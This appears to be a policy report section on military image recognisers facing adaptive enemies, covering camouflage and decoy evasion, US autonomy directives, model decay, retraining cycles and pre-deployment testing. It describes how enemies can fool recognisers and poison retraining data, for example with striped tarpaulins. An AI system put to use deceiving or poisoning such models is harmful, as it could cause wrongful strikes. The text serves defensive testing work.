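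Software on board a drone can help it withstand jamming by continuing to follow a target after the pilot loses the picture. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine. Jamming has given both armies a reason to rely more on recognition models. It also makes the models' errors more serious, because a pilot who has lost the link cannot correct a wrong choice. If onboard recognition becomes decisive, armies would next try to counter it by changing how their vehicles look.

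Bondar and Mande leave it unclear how far the armies have gone toward full autonomy. They write that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later in the same paper they say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The paper also gives no date for any individual countermeasure or the response to it, so it does not show whether one round of the contest takes weeks or many months. To work out how long a recogniser stays useful, an analyst would need to know when a new cover or decoy first appeared, when it became common, and when a corrected model reached the units.

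The armies also change the data their own models see. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, according to CSIS, and uses hundreds of thousands a month. A model that works with one drone's camera may do worse with another's, even if the enemy does nothing. This variety also gives a Russian recogniser a long and changing list of Ukrainian drone classes to identify.

Bondar and Mande want the United States to gain experience with autonomy in its own exercises before the next war. These exercises could reveal a good deal about adaptation if the opposing side had the freedom and the motive to cheat, as the Marines did. If the opposing side followed a script, the exercises would mostly show how the model copes with tactics the scriptwriters had thought of.

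### What the National Academies concluded

In their 2023 report, the National Academies treated enemy action as part of normal operating conditions. The committee wrote that even with strong computer security, an adversary can attack a model through camouflage, concealment and deception, or alter the surroundings so that the model misclassifies an object. It still considered network access to the software and data the greater risk.

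The committee was sceptical of much academic research on attacks. Attacks that need unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against a deployed Air Force system with the usual protections, though an attack developed on a more accessible model may also work on the protected one. Research on defences mostly measures performance on benchmark datasets, which the committee found inadequate for simulating attacks in operations. Performance often falls as robustness improves, and the committee judged that nobody understood this trade-off well even on the benchmarks. The two detectors show the same trade-off on a small scale, since the mixture protects against nets but scores 24 points lower against mostly bare vehicles.

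The committee also found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against novel ones. For example, engineers could have added pictures of cardboard boxes to the Squad X training data, but that might not have helped against the somersaults. The report recommends that the Air Force fund research on the trade-off, test against both known and novel attacks, and consider direct human intervention to keep a system working under attack. It also recommends that red teams, which play the enemy, work closely with the testers. A red team can try many more ideas than a developer working alone, but an enemy can keep trying new ones after the red team's time runs out.

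### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will function as anticipated in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

The Department of Defense's 2012 version said that these measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, and did not mention countermeasures. Scharre (2023) called the new wording, "provide sufficient confidence", a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no test can ensure performance against countermeasures that nobody has thought of. Mentioning countermeasures makes the duty more specific, but the new text also limits it to practicable ones. A tester could reasonably ignore soldiers who somersault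 for 300 metres, but a cardboard box is harder to dismiss. The clause does not specify who decides what is practicable.

Other parts of the directive deal with change after the first tests:

- Testers must confirm that the algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data.
- The service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.
- Most autonomous weapons outside certain defensive and non-lethal uses need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if the expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier one.

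The approval rule addresses modified weapons. If the enemy introduces a new decoy and the weapon stays the same, the duty to monitor applies, but it is less clear whether anyone must seek new approval. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Such cases are most likely during a war, when opponents have the most reason to adapt. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules.

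The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of "failure". It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements, meaning attacks on things commanders did not intend to hit, to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. Overlooking tanks hidden under netting would not cause unintended engagements, although a weapon that did so might violate the separate requirement to function as anticipated. The directive applies only to weapons, so software that only marks up video for analysts probably falls outside it, even if a strike later depends on the result.

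On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In July, Tan (2026) argued for a limited update to the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

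The memorandum orders agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and robust, though it does not mention the clause on adaptive adversaries. It defines reliability in the usual way, in terms of given conditions, but defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance even outside the intended conditions. Robustness matters more than reliability against an opponent who chooses the conditions.

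Monitoring may be the weak point in practice. A unit that does not monitor its model may not learn about a new decoy until it has wasted missiles on it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials, each involved with a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether their system would be continuously monitored after deployment, and six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Because it asked about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, it does not show that anyone broke the directive.

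### What adaptation costs the enemy

A model can be useful even after the enemy has learned to evade it, because evasion slows the enemy down. Crews need time to put up nets and take them down, and a column that breaks up to hide under trees arrives late. The detector game left out these delays by letting the enemy use nets without any penalty.

Suppose instead that the time and mobility a crew loses by using a net are as bad for it as a 20-point rise in its chance of being found. Detector A finds 90 per cent of bare vehicles and 30 per cent of netted ones. Adding 20 points for the net brings the total burden on a netted vehicle to 50, which is less than 90, so the enemy still nets every vehicle. A test would measure only the 30 per cent detection rate and miss the other 20 points, which are two-fifths of the burden that A imposes. If the burden of using a net were more than 60 points, crews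 would leave it off and A would still find 90 per cent of vehicles.

Adding 20 points to a vehicle's burden for using a net also changes the best mixture. The army should then use A half the time, which gives every vehicle a burden of 70 points, with or without a net, compared with 60 when nets added no points.

Whether this argument holds in practice depends on how much the countermeasure burdens the enemy and on what the model is for. A gun that fires from a prepared position loses little by sitting under a net, whereas a tank in an attack may lose a lot. If an army fires an expensive missile at a cheap dummy, the exchange costs it more than it costs the enemy. The Marines who somersaulted to the robot could hardly have fought on the way, but the robot would still have failed as a guard, because they reached it without setting off an alarm.

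Testers should also credit the model only with the adaptation that it causes. An enemy that already uses nets to hide from human drone pilots may make no further effort when a recognition model is introduced. To measure the model's effect, testers could have an opposing force prepare once against human observers alone and once against observers with the model, then record how many more hours it spends and how much less distance it covers in the second case.

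## Whether retraining can keep pace with change

When an enemy evades a recogniser with a new camouflage net or decoy, the army using the recogniser can retrain it on images of that net or decoy. The retrained version helps only if it reaches the troops before the enemy changes again. Engineers therefore compare how long a model stays accurate enough to use, called its shelf life, with how long an update takes.

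### The steps of an update

| Step | What happens | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone realises that accuracy has fallen | The model keeps giving answers, and nobody yet knows which are wrong |
| Collect | Units record new images and send them back | Slow or jammed radio links |
| Label | People or software attach the correct answers | Too few qualified people, or facts that emerge only later |
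| Train | Computers adjust the model | Very large data sets |
| Test | Testers measure the new version's errors | Too few labelled images from the new conditions |
| Approve | Officials authorise its use | Reviews by several offices |
| Distribute | Units install it | Poor links and different hardware |

An army can be slow to notice that a model is outdated because the model still appears to work. *Machine Learning Intrusion Detection in Big Data Era* (Viegas, Santin and Abreu) describes this problem in intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. The detector keeps classifying traffic after its model has become obsolete, and the administrator does not know when its accuracy drops.

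Labels can arrive long after the data. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes both delayed labels and concept drift as problems for security software. A drone unit may learn only days after a strike that the launcher was a plywood decoy, and until then the image has the wrong label or none.

Training on terabytes of data can take days or weeks, according to Viegas and colleagues. A military image recogniser that starts from a pretrained network and trains on a few thousand new pictures needs much less computing, and labelling the pictures probably takes longer than the training.

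Retrained models are harder to distribute in war than in an office. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. A network with eight million adjustable values, each stored in four bytes, is about 32 megabytes and would take about seven hours to send over a radio link that carries 10 kilobits a second. Sending back 10,000 new images of 200 kilobytes each would take nearly 19 days, so a poor link can delay data collection far more than model distribution.

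### Decay rate and shelf life

The US Air Force asked RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to consider what AI cannot do in war. In the second of five volumes of *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied two common cybersecurity tasks: detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. They found distributional shift in the data for both tasks, but how easily a test could detect it depended on the dataset.

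They recommend a segmentation test for any AI-based security system. Engineers divide labelled data by date, train a model on one period and measure its accuracy on later ones. If accuracy falls as the gap between the periods grows, the engineers can estimate a decay rate, and from that the model's likely shelf life before it needs complete retraining.

For example, suppose a model's accuracy starts at 90 per cent and decays toward 40 per cent with a time constant of 60 days. After t days its accuracy is

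a(t) = 0.40 + 0.50 × e^(−t/60)

and the part above 40 per cent shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size every 60 days. If m is the lowest accuracy a commander will accept, the shelf life is 60 × ln(0.50/(m − 0.40)) days. That gives 31 days for a minimum of 70 per cent and 13 days for a minimum of 80 per cent. The shelf life therefore depends on the task as well as on the model, and two users of the same software may need to replace it at different times.

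Steier and colleagues also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as a further way to detect or confirm a shift. It compares the values of one feature, such as the length of a connection, in old and new data. Let F_old(x) be the share of old values no greater than x, and F_new(x) the same share for new values. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If 70 per cent of last year's connections lasted no more than two seconds but only 45 per cent of this month's did, D is at least 0.25.

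The test needs no labels, so it can help with the first step of the cycle, when nobody yet knows which answers are wrong. But on a busy network it would raise alarms over changes too small to matter, because the threshold for significance falls as samples grow. With two samples of 100 values each, D must exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but with a million values each, 0.002 is enough. The test also uses only inputs, so it misses concept drift, which the segmentation test can detect once someone has labelled the new data.

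### The need for recent data

RAND's researchers concluded that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality. If data must be recent to be useful, developers have less of it to train on, which limits how well the model can perform.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose an army labels 100 images a day and trains on those from the last W days. As in the earlier steppe and forest example, the error rate is 2 per cent plus 200/√n percentage points, where n is the number of training images, but here it also rises by 0.2 points for each day of the images' average age.

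| Days of images used | Number of images | Error from too few images | Error from old images | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 6.3 points | 1.0 point | 9.3% |
| 21 | 2,100 | 4.4 points | 2.1 points | 8.5% |
| 90 | 9,000 | 2.1 points | 9.0 points | 13.1% |

The army gets the lowest error by training on about three weeks of images, even if it has stored years of them. If conditions changed twice as fast, the best window would shrink to about two weeks, and the lowest possible error would rise to about 10 per cent. Faster labelling would help more than a larger archive. At the original rate of change, labelling 400 images a day would lower the error to about 6 per cent.

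The example is too simple because it treats all old images as equally harmful. Pictures of a tank in last year's snow become useful again when snow returns. RAND's finding applies most strongly to data whose correct labels have changed, or that show equipment and tactics the enemy has abandoned.

### Decay in five years of network traffic

Viegas and colleagues measured how detectors decay on real network traffic. They used recordings of 15 minutes a day from 2012 to 2016 on a link between Japan and the United States, about 300 billion packets in all. They trained several detectors on January 2012 and ran them on the next five years of traffic without updating them.

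One of these was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The share of attacks it found fell by 11 per cent in the first month after training. At its worst, in November 2015, it found only 19 per cent of attacks. The share of normal traffic it classified correctly changed little, and for most of the detectors that share improved in May 2013. Only about 2 per cent of the records were attacks, so an administrator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the decay. A fall of 60 percentage points in the share of attacks found would lower overall accuracy by 1.2 points.

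They then varied how often they updated the random forest in 2016. Its average accuracy was about 91 per cent with daily updates, almost 5 per cent better than with weekly updates. Accuracy kept falling as the interval grew to about three weeks.

The labels are a weakness of this study. Viegas and colleagues had too much traffic to label by hand, so they used software that labels unusual traffic as attacks and the rest as normal. Part of the measured decay may reflect changes in what the software marked as unusual. The study still covers far more time than most tests and measures decay on a link in real use.

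An alternative to faster updates may be a model that stays accurate for longer. A detector classifies network traffic from features such as the number of packets and their average size, and developers usually choose the features that work best on data from the training period. Viegas and colleagues instead trained on the first half of a period and also scored each choice of features on the second half, which favoured features that stayed useful. Their detector kept its accuracy for eight weeks, compared with two for the usual kind. An army that can't update a model more than once every two months may gain more from a longer-lasting model than from a slightly more accurate one.

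### Gradual decay and sudden failure

A decay rate describes accuracy that falls smoothly with time, but a model's accuracy can also drop suddenly. Freas, Harrison and Long (2019), in *High Performance Attack Estimation in Large-Scale Network Flows*, tested decision trees on a week of artificial traffic containing 15 kinds of attack. When they mixed the days together for training and testing, accuracy was about 98 per cent. A tree trained only on Monday's traffic scored 97 per cent on Tuesday, 64 on Wednesday, more than 99 on Thursday and 71 on Friday.

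The model did not decay day by day, since it scored highest on Thursday. Freas and colleagues explain that Monday's traffic contained no attacks. A tree trained only on normal traffic labels everything normal, so its score on each of the other days is that day's share of normal traffic. Trees trained on four days and tested on the fifth are more informative. They scored 80 per cent on Wednesday but only 69 per cent on Friday, which is worse than labelling everything normal. More data from the same week did not help with attacks that occurred only on Friday.

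*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint, separates the two causes with a controlled comparison on ten days of test traffic. It measures performance by macro-F1, an average over all classes that runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common attacks equally. Three kinds of model scored about 0.8 when the data were divided randomly into training and test sets. They did equally well when trained on the earliest 60 per cent of each class and tested on the latest 40 per cent. When a single cut in time separated the training data from the test data, the score fell to about 0.02, because seven families of attack appeared only after the cut. The random forest detected none of these attacks, though it raised false alarms on only about one normal connection in a thousand.

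Ten days is too short to rule out slow decay, which Viegas and colleagues found over months. But an engineer who fitted a smooth curve to the results of the single cut would estimate how long the model would last when it had not deteriorated with time. In that case it is more useful to ask how often new attacks appear and how quickly someone can label the first examples. The same applies to a recogniser when the enemy introduces a new decoy.

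A decay rate from one dataset may not apply to another, even when the decay is gradual. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found striking differences in the performance of malware detectors over the same period on two widely used collections of Android programs, as reported in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*. If performance differs this much between two collections of phone software, an army should not use studies of network traffic to estimate how long its drone images will remain useful for training. It could instead run the segmentation test on its own dated images.

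### How delay and frequency affect accuracy

An army can update often and still use old data. Suppose a new version arrives every T days, and its training data are L days old when it reaches the troops. The delay L includes labelling, training, testing, approval and distribution. Each version is in use while its data age from L to L + T days. Averaging the decay curve a(t) over that time gives

mean accuracy = 0.40 + 0.50 × (60/T) × (e^(−L/60) − e^(−(L+T)/60))

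| Age of data at release | Update every 7 days | Update every 30 days | Update every 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 82% | 75% | 54% |
| 30 days | 69% | 64% | 50% |
| 180 days | 42% | 42% | 41% |

Monthly updates using week-old data (75 per cent) do better than weekly updates using month-old data (69 per cent). With six-month-old data, updating more often makes almost no difference, because even a daily update would deliver a model that has already lost most of its advantage. When the delay L and the update interval T are both short, the average age of the data is about L + T/2, so shortening the delay by a day helps about twice as much as shortening the interval by a day.

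A programme can therefore report weekly releases and still perform badly. If each weekly update took 30 days to prepare, the programme would have four or five versions in preparation at once, each needing labels and tests, and would score 13 points lower than if each version took a week to prepare.

The model's numbers are invented, and it assumes that accuracy decays smoothly and that every update restores it to the same starting curve. A similar calculation works for sudden changes. If the enemy introduces a new decoy at a random moment, developers next gather training data T/2 days later on average, and the new version arrives L days after that. The army waits about 45 days when T and L are both 30 days, and between 10 and 11 days when both are a week. An enemy that changes its decoys every 40 days would stay ahead of an army on the 30-day schedule most of the time. The real wait may be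 longer, because the estimate assumes that the few images collected since the change are enough to learn from.

### The US Navy's underwater detectors

The US Navy uses uncrewed underwater vehicles to look for mines and other threats, and updating their recognition models used to take months. Verdict (2024) reports that the models were inaccurate and slow to adapt, so in 2022 the Navy began a joint project called AMMO with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Five software companies built the prototypes and then moved into production, according to ExecutiveBiz.

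Both kinds of change matter underwater. Alex Campbell, DIU's Navy lead, told Latent AI, one of the five companies, that the sea floor looks different in the Red Sea and off Hawaii, and that opponents constantly change their tactics. The Navy can predict a change of ocean and, if it has recordings from the Red Sea, retrain a model before the vehicles arrive, but it cannot do this for a mine that nobody has seen.

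DIU's *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists most of the steps in an update cycle. The software has to monitor models in use, get data off the vehicle efficiently, retrain the model, translate it for the vehicle's hardware, and validate it before sending it back. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy cut the time for an update by 97 per cent, from six months to a few days, at an exercise in autumn 2023. An official quoted by Domino Data Lab, another of the companies, said participants collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to the operators during the exercise.

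Such a large cut suggests that most of the old six months went on waiting and manual work, because the new software could not have removed the delay if computers had needed that long to train the model. The published figures do not divide the time between labelling, testing and approval, so they do not show which of these the project shortened most.

The accounts also differ on how long each stage took. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* reports that the retraining cycle fell from 12 months to 6 days, and that the time to deploy a model to the vehicles fell from 6 months to 6 days. Domino sells the software, so it has reason to choose the starting point that makes the improvement look largest. If the two stages must run one after the other, an update takes 12 days.

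In the illustrative model, cutting both L and T from 180 days to 6 would raise mean accuracy from 41 to 83 per cent. The real gain could be much smaller or larger, because the AMMO figures measure time, not how many mines the vehicles found. An exercise also gives developers a known start date, staff ready to label the data, and a safe place to recover the vehicles, all of which a navy at war might lack.

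Ukraine continually adds new combat images to its training platform, which helps with collection and labelling. But the published accuracy figures for its models and for Project Maven do not measure how long it takes to field a corrected model after Russian forces or insurgents adopt a new tactic, so they do not show whether either programme keeps pace with its opponents.

### The January 2026 strategy

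The Pentagon now treats speed as a requirement in itself. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered its AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made the ability to do so a primary criterion for buying models. The department also wants updates to reach operators "faster than the enemy can adapt" and calls for feedback from them within days.

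Several other rules support this aim:

- Seven leading projects have to report each month on how fast they deploy AI and how long their cycles take.
- Any office that refuses the AI office's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days.
- Programme managers have to buy systems with modular designs, so that other suppliers can replace a component.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that are not set by statute.

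The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to sharing data and approving software. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks". In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

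Some of these rules address real delays. Access to data was a common complaint in GAO's 2022 audit, and a modular design makes it easier to install a new recogniser in an old vehicle. But the 30-day limit starts when a company releases a model, not when field conditions change. A commercial model could reach every unit within a week of its release yet contain no images of the enemy's latest decoy. In the illustrative model, the rule shortens the last part of L but does not change the age of the training data on release day.

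The memo requires programmes to measure speed, usage and mission impact, and bases future funding mainly on usage and impact. It does not require them to estimate how quickly their models lose accuracy, although RAND had recommended this to the Air Force two years earlier. Without that estimate, an official cannot tell whether a 30-day cycle is too slow or needlessly fast for a given model.

The memo also does not mention Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that requires tests against adapting opponents. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive it. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not define alignment, which could mean agreement between offices or a match between what an AI system does and what its users want. In either case, whether speed is worth the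 risk depends on how fast a particular model decays and how badly an untested version could fail.

### The costs of faster updates

If a team gets a fixed number of labelled test images each year, releasing new versions of a model more often leaves fewer images to test each one. With 1,200 new images a year, it can test two versions on 600 images each or 52 versions on 23 each. It could reuse the same images for every version, but a test set from January may not show how a model will perform in March.

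Testing also adds to the delay. In the illustrative model, weekly updates with a seven-day delay give a mean accuracy of 82 per cent. Another week of testing before each release would lower it to 77 per cent. Suppose that some new versions are faulty and score only 40 per cent, and that the extra week would catch all of them, so the army would keep using the previous version instead. The extra week would then raise mean accuracy only if more than about one version in eight was faulty. An army might reasonably skip it for software that suggests where an analyst should look. Mean accuracy is the wrong measure for a weapon, because a single faulty version could attack the army's own troops.

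Quick repairs can hide a fault from the people who monitor a model. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* tests a detector that was trained on one set of traffic and performed worse than chance on two others. Readjusting its confidence scores with the earliest tenth of the new data, without changing the detector itself, brought its stated confidence close to its real accuracy on both sets. However, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector then reached about 0.71 on one set and only 0.26 on the other. An operator who checked only whether confidence matched accuracy would have thought both repairs equally good.

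Frequent retraining can also erase what a model learned earlier. A neural network uses the same adjustable values to recognise objects in summer and winter, so training only on recent snow scenes can change the values it used to recognise tanks on grass. A test on this week's images would show an improvement but miss this loss, which would appear in spring. Viegas and colleagues warn of a similar effect in network traffic, where a model fitted too closely to one period does worse in the next.

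Developers can reduce the loss by mixing older images into each training set and testing every version on past conditions. They can also keep old versions and return to one when its conditions come back, for example if the enemy takes down its nets. These precautions take time and storage, and someone has to decide which old images are still labeled correctly.

An enemy can exploit retraining. Suppose it covers civilian trucks with a distinctive striped tarpaulin for a week, while the army that is training the recogniser collects images and correctly labels the trucks as civilian. The update may teach the recogniser a shortcut it would not otherwise have learned, that striped tarpaulins mean civilian trucks. The enemy can then cover its ammunition trucks with the same tarpaulins.

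Short training windows make it easier for an enemy to distort the training data through deception. A week of deception affects a third of the data if developers use the last 21 days of images, but only 2 per cent if they use a full year. Automatic labelling, which makes fast updates possible, can also help the enemy. If software labels everything common as normal, as it did in the study by Viegas and colleagues, an attacker may get an action labelled as normal by repeating it often enough.

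The National Academies listed the supply of training and test data among the risks specific to AI, and suggested tests that imitate an enemy's actions in every phase of a model's life, including retraining. For a weekly update, a red team would try to corrupt the new images before developers train on them. People could also check a sample of the labels against other evidence, for example to confirm who owns the trucks under the tarpaulins, but each check takes time, so the data would be older when the model reaches the troops.

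## Testing before deployment and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Each time developers retrain a model, someone has to decide whether the new version is good enough to field. Testers can estimate how often it fails in the conditions they try. For other conditions, an army can run software that flags unfamiliar inputs, or it can forbid the model's use.

### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose a model passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

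(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore supports a failure rate below 1 per cent, and supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such trials. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 470 trials to support a rate below 1 per cent.

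Whether a 1 per cent error rate is acceptable depends partly on how often the army uses the model. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that US Central Command used a language model to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. If one target in a hundred were wrong, people would have had to catch about ten errors that day.

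The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred passes over one range on one afternoon share the same light, weather and parked vehicles, so they may provide only as much information as a handful of independent trials. If 300 trials produce no failures but only 10 of them took place in fog, the bound on the failure rate in fog is 26 per cent, and a unit that fights mostly in fog should plan with that figure.

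*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report by Kroll and Berzins (2022), gives the example of a model that identifies aircraft parts. If nearly all the parts come from fixed-wing aircraft, the model can get every helicopter part wrong and still have a low average error rate. Kroll and Berzins recommend measuring a separate error rate for each group that matters. Experts have to choose the groups, because no procedure can find the right divisions from the data alone.

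### How the number of conditions grows

Suppose testers distinguish six terrains, five kinds of weather, four sensor settings and five enemy behaviours. That makes 600 combinations. Running 300 clean trials of each would require 180,000 in total, which would take almost ten years at 50 a day. If testers also distinguished four times of day, the total would rise to 720,000.

Testers can save effort by covering every pair of settings instead of every full combination. The original four factors produce 149 pairs, such as snow with a steep sensor angle, and each trial covers six of them, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can include them all. These trials can expose a pair that makes the model fail nearly every time. They provide little evidence about less frequent failures, because one trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. They may also miss a failure that needs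 three settings together, such as snow, a steep angle and a camouflage net.

Simulators can run far more trials than a test range, but somebody still has to choose what to simulate. Kroll and Berzins discuss a system designed to detect submarine periscopes. Real recordings for this task contain mostly empty sea. Simulated periscopes can fill the gap, but nobody can ensure that they resemble the ones a navy will meet in a future conflict. The list of five enemy behaviours has the same weakness, because no number of trials of those five would measure the model's failure rate against a sixth.

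### Why software-safety methods do not carry over

Engineers usually judge the safety of software against a written specification. Verification checks that the program does what the specification requires, and validation checks that the specification describes what the program's users want. A specification for landing gear might forbid retraction while the aircraft's weight is on the wheels, and a tester can look for cases that break this rule.

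Kroll and Berzins explain that a learned model has no written specification, only one implicit in the training data and the objective that training optimises. Testers therefore check the model's answers against the labels on more images, which cannot show whether the patterns it has learned will hold in a war. The model also has no separate rule for an image it got wrong, so engineers cannot repair it as programmers often repair ordinary software, by correcting the line of code that caused the failure.

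Mathematical proof can establish some narrower claims. Researchers have proved that a small neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions has certain properties for all possible inputs, but their method is hard to extend to large networks. Another method, interval bound propagation, works on larger networks and can guarantee that the output will stay the same if no pixel changes by more than a small fixed amount. The guarantee does not cover a camouflage net, which changes thousands of pixels by large amounts.

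Past success is also weak evidence, because a system with no recorded problems may not yet have faced difficult conditions. Kroll and Berzins cite hospital software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software became less useful over time in one hospital and did not transfer well to others, even though doctors and patients were not trying to deceive it. They recommend that designers assume the learned component will sometimes fail and surround it with fault detection and backup systems. Proof methods may have improved since 2022, but such improvements would not supply the missing specification.

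### What the National Academies recommended

The US Air Force traditionally tests a weapon in two phases. Developmental testing checks whether the weapon meets its technical specifications, and operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can carry out a mission with it in realistic conditions. In 2023 the National Academies found no clear distinction between these phases for AI, which developers have to retrain and retest after fielding. They also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, acquiring and sustaining AI, and that the Pentagon's operational test office had issued no formal department-wide guidance on AI.

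The National Academies made several recommendations about how the Air Force should organise this work:

- A general or senior civilian should lead AI testing, with enough authority and money to change practice across the service. Nobody below the Secretary and the service chiefs had that authority.
- Testing should continue from design through use, with developers, testers and operators working together throughout.
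- The service should buy AI under more flexible rules, and link new products to operational needs it has already approved.
- Where practical, AI should be part of a weapon programme's own test plan from the start. The committee warned that delays to an aircraft's flight tests could then hold up a model that was ready.

The committee also agreed with the operational test office that a system capable of lethal effects needs a new operational test before each substantive update reaches the field. It suggested that a short test in a realistic simulation could be enough. This would keep updates fast, but if the simulation was built before the enemy changed its tactics, passing the test would only show that the model works under the old conditions.

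A test official asked the committee, "How much testing is enough?" The committee, which had been asking the same question, answered that it depends on urgency, risk and how much an update changes. The 3/n bound quantifies part of that answer. Once officials have chosen an acceptable failure rate and decided which conditions matter, it gives the minimum number of failure-free trials.

### Guidance and test offices since 2023

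The Pentagon has since issued the formal guidance it lacked. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in February 2025, and a companion volume on autonomous systems was finished that September (Department of Defense, 2025). According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set requirements for programmes and guidebooks explain how to meet them.

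The office that wrote the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, then lost most of its staff. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a GAO audit of the office. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. Staffing recovered to 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. In February 2026 it covered only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route.

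The staff cuts do not explain the whole fall, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing or the Pentagon cancelled them. GAO documented a risk, but no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. However, staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, often outside their fields, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. An enemy can use jamming to make a model's inputs unfamiliar, so this lack of expertise matters more for AI than you would expect from the staff numbers alone.

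A separate office promotes the responsible use of AI. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were still incomplete in April.

The public can also see less of the test results, because the Pentagon withdrew its public weapons-testing reports in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays an article from Responsible Statecraft, says the withdrawal covers 25 years of annual reports and that the Pentagon feared opponents could use AI to assemble unclassified details into a map of weaknesses. The fear is reasonable for a recogniser, since an enemy that knew the conditions in which it failed would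 try to fight in them. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that nobody tested the model in those conditions.

### How a monitor flags unfamiliar inputs

Because no test can cover everything, developers can add a monitor that checks each input while the model is in use. The monitor first gives the input a score for how unusual it is. The model's own confidence is a poor score, since it can stay high on images of unknown objects. A common alternative uses φ(x), the list of numbers that a network computes from an image x:

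s(x) = the smallest distance between φ(x) and φ(xᵢ), over all training images xᵢ

Developers next choose a threshold. They might score several thousand familiar images kept out of training and set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the scores exceed it. This fixes the false-alarm rate on familiar images. Developers cannot fix the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses in the same way, because they have no sample of the unfamiliar images it will receive in the war.

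When an input's unfamiliarity score exceeds the threshold, the system can decline to answer, pass the image to a person or switch to a simpler backup. Declining is safe for software that suggests where an analyst should look, but less safe for a missile-defence system with seconds to act. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot pass the image to its pilot.

The table shows the trade-off for an invented monitor. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for familiar images and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The system receives 10,000 images a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar.

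| Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images missed | False alarms a day | Unfamiliar images caught a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16% | 1,571 | 84 |
| 5% | 36% | 495 | 64 |
| 1% | 63% | 99 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 86% | 10 | 14 |

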